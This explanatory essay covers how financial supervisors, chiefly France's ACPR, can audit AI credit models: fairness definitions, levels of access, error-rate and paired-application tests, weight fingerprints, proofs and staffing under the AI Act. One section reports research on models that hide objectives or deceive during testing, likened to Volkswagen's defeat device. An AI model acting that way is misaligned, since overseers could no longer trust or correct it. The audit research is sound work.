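With this claim, the hard part is the meaning. ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), a presentation by France's banking and insurance supervisor, gives three definitions of equal treatment:

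- The bank approves the same proportion of each group.
- Among people who would repay, the bank approves the same proportion of each group.
- Among people the bank approves, the same proportion of each group repays.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 80 of the women and 50 of the men would repay. A perfect network approves exactly those 130 people. In both groups, it approves everyone who would repay, and everyone it approves repays. But it approves 80 per cent of the women and only 50 per cent of the men. An inspector who correctly compared approval rates would find against the bank, and one who correctly applied either of the other definitions would clear it.

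ACPR also gives no universal figure for how large a gap counts as bias, so someone has to set the definition and the threshold before the inspector sees any results.

### Queries, weights and documents

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, an inspector can only send the system inputs and look at the outputs. With grey-box access, the inspector also sees some of the system's internal information. With white-box access, the inspector can examine the weights and internal activity, and can retrain the model. Documentary access, which the paper calls "outside-the-box", covers the training data, source code, design records and results of the company's own tests.

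In the mortgage case, ten test applications are enough to expose the pattern of refusals. With the weights, an inspector can use gradients to search for applicants whom the network treats strangely, which is much faster than guessing. The inspector might learn from the documents that the bank trained the network to imitate its old loan officers instead of to predict repayment. That would explain where the prejudice came from, and the inspector might never work it out from the weights.

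Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that failures exist but can't, without further assumptions, guarantee that there are none. The 3/*n* rule avoids this limit only by assuming that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases that matter. White-box access can sometimes provide better evidence. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adopting their politics. A thousand even-handed conversations would be reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model can't act on information it doesn't have. However, the inspector's probe might be too weak to find the information.

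Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. Documents can be out of date or describe a system the company never released. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that queries are necessary but not enough.

Companies worry that inspectors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting inspectors run their tools remotely without being able to copy the weights, or develop tests on a mock model for the company to run on the real one. Inspectors could also work at the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. An inspector checking a bank's credit network would probably need only a desk in the bank's office.

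### Claims that behavioural tests can't settle

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI laws and standards increasingly presume evidence that testers can't supply. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they compared the access its accepted evidence seems to assume with the access independent testers normally get. They call the shortfall the "audit gap". Under every framework they rated, testers lacked the access needed to check at least one kind of claim.

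They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for claims about bias, robustness to specified changes, or whether a model can do something. They object to relying on these tests for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in much the same way, because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

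The paper describes the access of four organisations that test the leading companies' models before release:

| Tester | Usual access |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Queries, with some internal access to some models |
| METR | Queries, under confidentiality agreements |
| Apollo Research | Queries and supporting documents |
| FAR.AI | Queries, with extra access for particular tests |

All of this access is voluntary, so a company can withdraw it. None of the four routinely publishes reproducible evidence from inside a model. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, only the team limited to queries failed to find the objective.

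Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices largely on the basis of tests, which counts against their position. They answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what the products can do. They also concede that evidence from inside a model may be no more reliable than tests. In some studies, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, or no better than random baselines. But one probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, although the researchers needed access that outside testers rarely get.

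The legal half of the argument is weaker than the technical half. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 frameworks against the original text and relied on summaries for the rest. They also had to infer what each framework assumes. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks, which Seth and Sankarapu interpret as a demand for proof that a model has no hidden objective. They admit that many laws may be designed to require a careful process because nobody can prove the outcome.

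One proposal is a trial in which a company supports a narrow claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence. An independent tester would try to reproduce each one and publish the result either way. If the trial failed, the proposal says, regulators should ask developers to substantiate less. That seems right, since a claim nobody can check gives the public very little, whether a bank or a developer signs it.

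Even complete access has limits, because whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no practical examination of it would find.

### Four checks that work now

An inspector can test most claims about a loan network. The simplest check is to repeat a decision. The inspector takes the refused applicant's logged income of 0.5 and debt of 0.6, runs them through the version of the network that the bank was using that day, and should get −0.1 again. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) warn in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, an ACPR discussion paper, that retraining makes old decisions impossible to reproduce unless the company archives every version it has used. The bank also needs to keep the rule for rescaling euros, as the expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case recognised. Under the AI Act, a bank may be free to delete its logs after six months unless another law requires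 it to keep them longer, so an applicant who complains after that could be too late for an inspector to repeat the decision.

An inspector can also measure the error rate on data the bank has never seen. Suppose the bank declares that its network classifies 95 per cent of borrowers correctly. The inspector tests it on 1,000 recent loans with known outcomes, and it classifies 930 correctly. The usual margin of error for a sample of this size is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 91.4 and 94.6 per cent, and the bank's claim fails. The inspector should keep the test cases secret, because Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows them can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

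*Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (Beau, 2025) describes LUCIA, a tool that ACPR inspectors already use during visits to test banks' money-laundering detection models on large volumes of transactions. Credit models are harder to test because refused applicants have no repayment records.

An inspector can test the effect of a single trait, such as address, by submitting paired applications that differ only in that trait. The loan network always gives the same answer to the same input, so if the two decisions differ, the address caused the difference. To estimate how often this happens, the inspector can run 1,000 real applications with both addresses. If 40 decisions change, the address affects the decision for 4 per cent of applicants, give or take 1.2 points. With a language model, the inspector has to submit each version repeatedly because the answer to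 the same input can vary.

Paired applications show whether one trait matters by itself. Even when they find no effect, a model's predictions can still differ between groups, so the inspector should compare the results for whole groups as well. ACPR gives an example from car insurance, in which 8.94 per cent of men and 8.20 per cent of women made a claim. A model that never received the driver's sex still predicted different rates for men and women once it had two other facts about each driver, and with ten it reproduced almost the whole difference. An inspector who changed only the sex on the form would have found no effect.

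Finally, an inspector with the weights can prove narrow properties. For the loan network, the four formulas are enough to prove that the bank never approves anyone whose debt exceeds their income, and a second inspector can check that proof in a minute. For a bigger network, both inspectors would need verification software, preferably written by different teams because the tools have bugs.

### Matching the network to the decisions

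These checks are useless if the bank shows the inspector one network and uses another. A fingerprint of the weights solves part of this problem. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula called a hash function calculates from a file. Changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The bank could send the supervisor a fingerprint whenever it puts a new version into service. At the inspection, the inspector would recalculate the fingerprint from the file and compare it with the one the bank sent.

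A match proves that the bank has handed over the network it registered, but not that this network made the decisions. To check that, the inspector can ask applicants for the scores the bank gave them, run their applications through the registered network, and compare the results. Applicants are a better source for the scores than the bank, because a dishonest bank could rewrite its own records.

Suppose the bank secretly used a different network for 1 per cent of applications. The two networks would almost never give exactly the same score, so an inspector who re-ran 300 applications would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. If the bank told applicants only whether it had approved them, and the two networks agreed on nine decisions out of ten, only one application in a thousand would show a mismatch, and the inspector would need to re-run about 3,000 for the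 same chance.

The inspector also has to allow for tiny differences caused by rounding. This is a bigger problem for language models, because a tiny difference can change one word, and then every word after it. Their output is also partly random, so the bank needs to record the random numbers as well as the application.

A cryptographic proof can link a decision to a network without revealing the network's weights. A bank, for example, publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the weights. Its computer treats every step of the calculation as an equation, then produces the proof, a small file that passes a mathematical check only if all the equations hold, apart from a negligible chance of error. Anyone can run the check, so two inspectors would get the same result.

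The drawback is that producing the proof takes a lot of computing. In 2024, "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reported that its system could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. An ordinary run takes a tiny fraction of that time. A bank could produce proofs for a sample of its loan decisions, and a small scoring network would need far less computing, but proving every answer from a popular chatbot would still be impractical. The proof also covers only the calculation, so it would hold even if a clerk had typed in the wrong income.

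Sealed hardware is an option that requires fewer resources. The processor runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of what it ran, so the inspector has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the bank. According to Seth and Sankarapu, inspectors can already use such hardware to run probes on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but they cannot yet use it to run the full set of internal tests on models with more than about 400 billion.

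### ACPR's four levels of explanation

Being able to reproduce a network's decisions is different from understanding them, and ACPR's scale for explanations makes this unusually clear. Dupont and colleagues define four levels:

1. **Observation:** what the algorithm is for, and how its outputs vary with its inputs.
2. **Justification:** why it produced a particular result.
3. **Approximation:** roughly how it works, using explanation methods and an analysis of its structure.
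4. **Replication:** a demonstration that it works correctly, based on a detailed review of the code, the data and the model.

The goal of the top level is to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. Dupont and colleagues state that this goal does not include fully understanding the model's inner workings, which may be impossible for deep neural networks. *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (2020), a commentary from the French engineering school Télécom Paris, concludes that even a black box could meet this standard.

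Some companies that worked with ACPR had programmed the same algorithm in as many as three languages to check that the versions agreed. This is a good way to catch programming errors, but it can't catch a fault that the model learned from its data. If a hospital had replicated the pneumonia model perfectly, including its asthma rule, every copy would have selected the same patients to be sent home.

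The level of explanation also depends on who is asking. In ACPR's examples, customers get level 1 or 2 and auditors get level 3. Level 4 is for the team that validates a model for calculating a company's solvency margin, the financial cushion it must hold. Télécom Paris objects that ACPR underestimates what customers need. The Court of Justice's later ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case supports this objection, since a description of a scoring system's purpose would not tell an applicant which procedure the company had actually applied.

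Dupont and colleagues also considered having the supervisor build its own "challenger" model to compare with the bank's. They estimate that a bank's credit model typically takes tens of employees several years to build, so a supervisor could hardly do this for every inspection. Testing the bank's model on the supervisor's own data is more realistic, although every bank stores its data in a different format.

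### Audit reports that cite the wrong evidence

More access doesn't help if the person writing the report misuses what they find. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this by having a language model write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify what the passage required and cite evidence. For some reports, the model was given notes and quotations from the text. For others, it was given internal evidence, such as labelled features that were active when a second language model read the passage. In one version, Yoo secretly took the internal evidence from a different passage.

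Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. A high score is good except in the last column:

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and quotations | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

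Reports written with internal evidence cited about ten items each instead of four, but tied their claims less closely to the passage. Most worryingly, 39 of the 60 reports written with mismatched evidence were largely correct about the passage while seriously misusing evidence that had nothing to do with it. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have accepted most of these reports.

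The experiment has limited implications for inspecting a bank. The auditor was a small language model, and people might do better. Internal evidence was also unlikely to help with this task, because a model's reaction to a law has little bearing on what the law requires. But any supervisor could copy the mismatched-file test by slipping evidence from another bank into a practice case and checking whether its inspectors, or the software that drafts their reports, noticed.

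### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent audit each year and publish the results, but it does not ensure that anyone can check the audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that these audits contain statistics on how people of different sexes and races fare. For instance, if a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the audit would report a ratio of 0.75, but the law does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

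*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, and some may not have used a tool that it covers. It is a serious weakness in the law that an outsider can't tell which.

The city's own enforcers had the same problem. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called their enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city struggled to identify violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to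 complain, and the city received two complaints in two years.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that city officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Reading public documents is about as simple as an inspection gets, and the two official bodies still disagreed widely. The reviewers needed a shared checklist and more training, and better access to the software wouldn't have fixed the disagreement.

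City & State (2026) reports that a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

### Staffing the AI Act

The EU has about a year to avoid similar problems before the AI Act's main duties for credit scoring begin. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires every member state to give its authorities enough resources and staff who understand AI, and to check each year whether those authorities need more.

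Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The EU's initial list of market surveillance authorities for AI nevertheless has around 2,000 entries, according to the law firm CMS's article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. That many authorities will find it hard to apply the same standards, and few of them are likely to have anyone who can test a neural network.

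France is probably better prepared than most countries, because ACPR has worked on the subject since 2018. But in July 2026, ACPR was still developing its audit method, and the French parliament had not yet confirmed it as the authority for high-risk AI in finance. ACPR said that existing financial rules already let it supervise banks' AI, but that it didn't yet use those powers in practice. It expected to publish a discussion paper on explainability by early 2027. Whether the Act covers simple methods such as logistic regression was still unclear, so some banks with readable models didn't know whether to expect an inspection.

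At the same meeting, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, described its seven-person AI team, made up of two people with doctorates in AI, one with a doctorate in cognitive science, two engineers and two lawyers. They monitor research, write guidance, advise companies and develop audit methods for the whole country. Beau expects ACPR to need help from research institutes, other supervisors and perhaps private firms. Sharing specialists makes sense because the checks on a loan network are much the same in Paris and Vienna.

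### Which claims would survive an inspection

| Claim | How an inspector would check it | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network gave this applicant −0.1 | Re-run the logged application on the archived version | Logs and the archived network | Verifiable |
| The network is right about 95 per cent of this year's borrowers | Test it on a secret sample with known outcomes | Queries and repayment records | Verifiable for that population |
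| A different address would change under 5 per cent of decisions | Submit paired applications | Queries | Verifiable for the addresses tested |
| The bank never approves anyone whose debt exceeds their income | Prove it, or find a counterexample | Weights | Verifiable for small networks and simple guards |
| The registered network made all of last year's decisions | Compare fingerprints and re-run a sample | Weights and applicants' scores | Partly verifiable, because a sample can miss rare substitutions |
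| The bank treats men and women equally | Compare outcomes under a definition fixed in advance | Queries and repayment records | Partly verifiable, because the definitions conflict |
| Debt was the main reason for the refusal | Repeat the attribution with a fixed method and reference | Queries | Partly verifiable, because another method could give another reason |
| Staff notice when the network is wrong | Add known errors to their cases and count how many they catch | The staff and their usual software | Partly verifiable, because staff may behave differently in a test |
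| A language model's written reasons are complete | Change facts it didn't mention and see whether the answer changes | Queries | Not verifiable, though a test can prove the claim false |
| This circuit explains how the model decides | Have several analysts search for the circuit independently | Weights | Not verifiable for now, since the analyses in Mahale's study mostly disagreed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Combine tests, probes and a search of the training data | Everything | Not verifiable |
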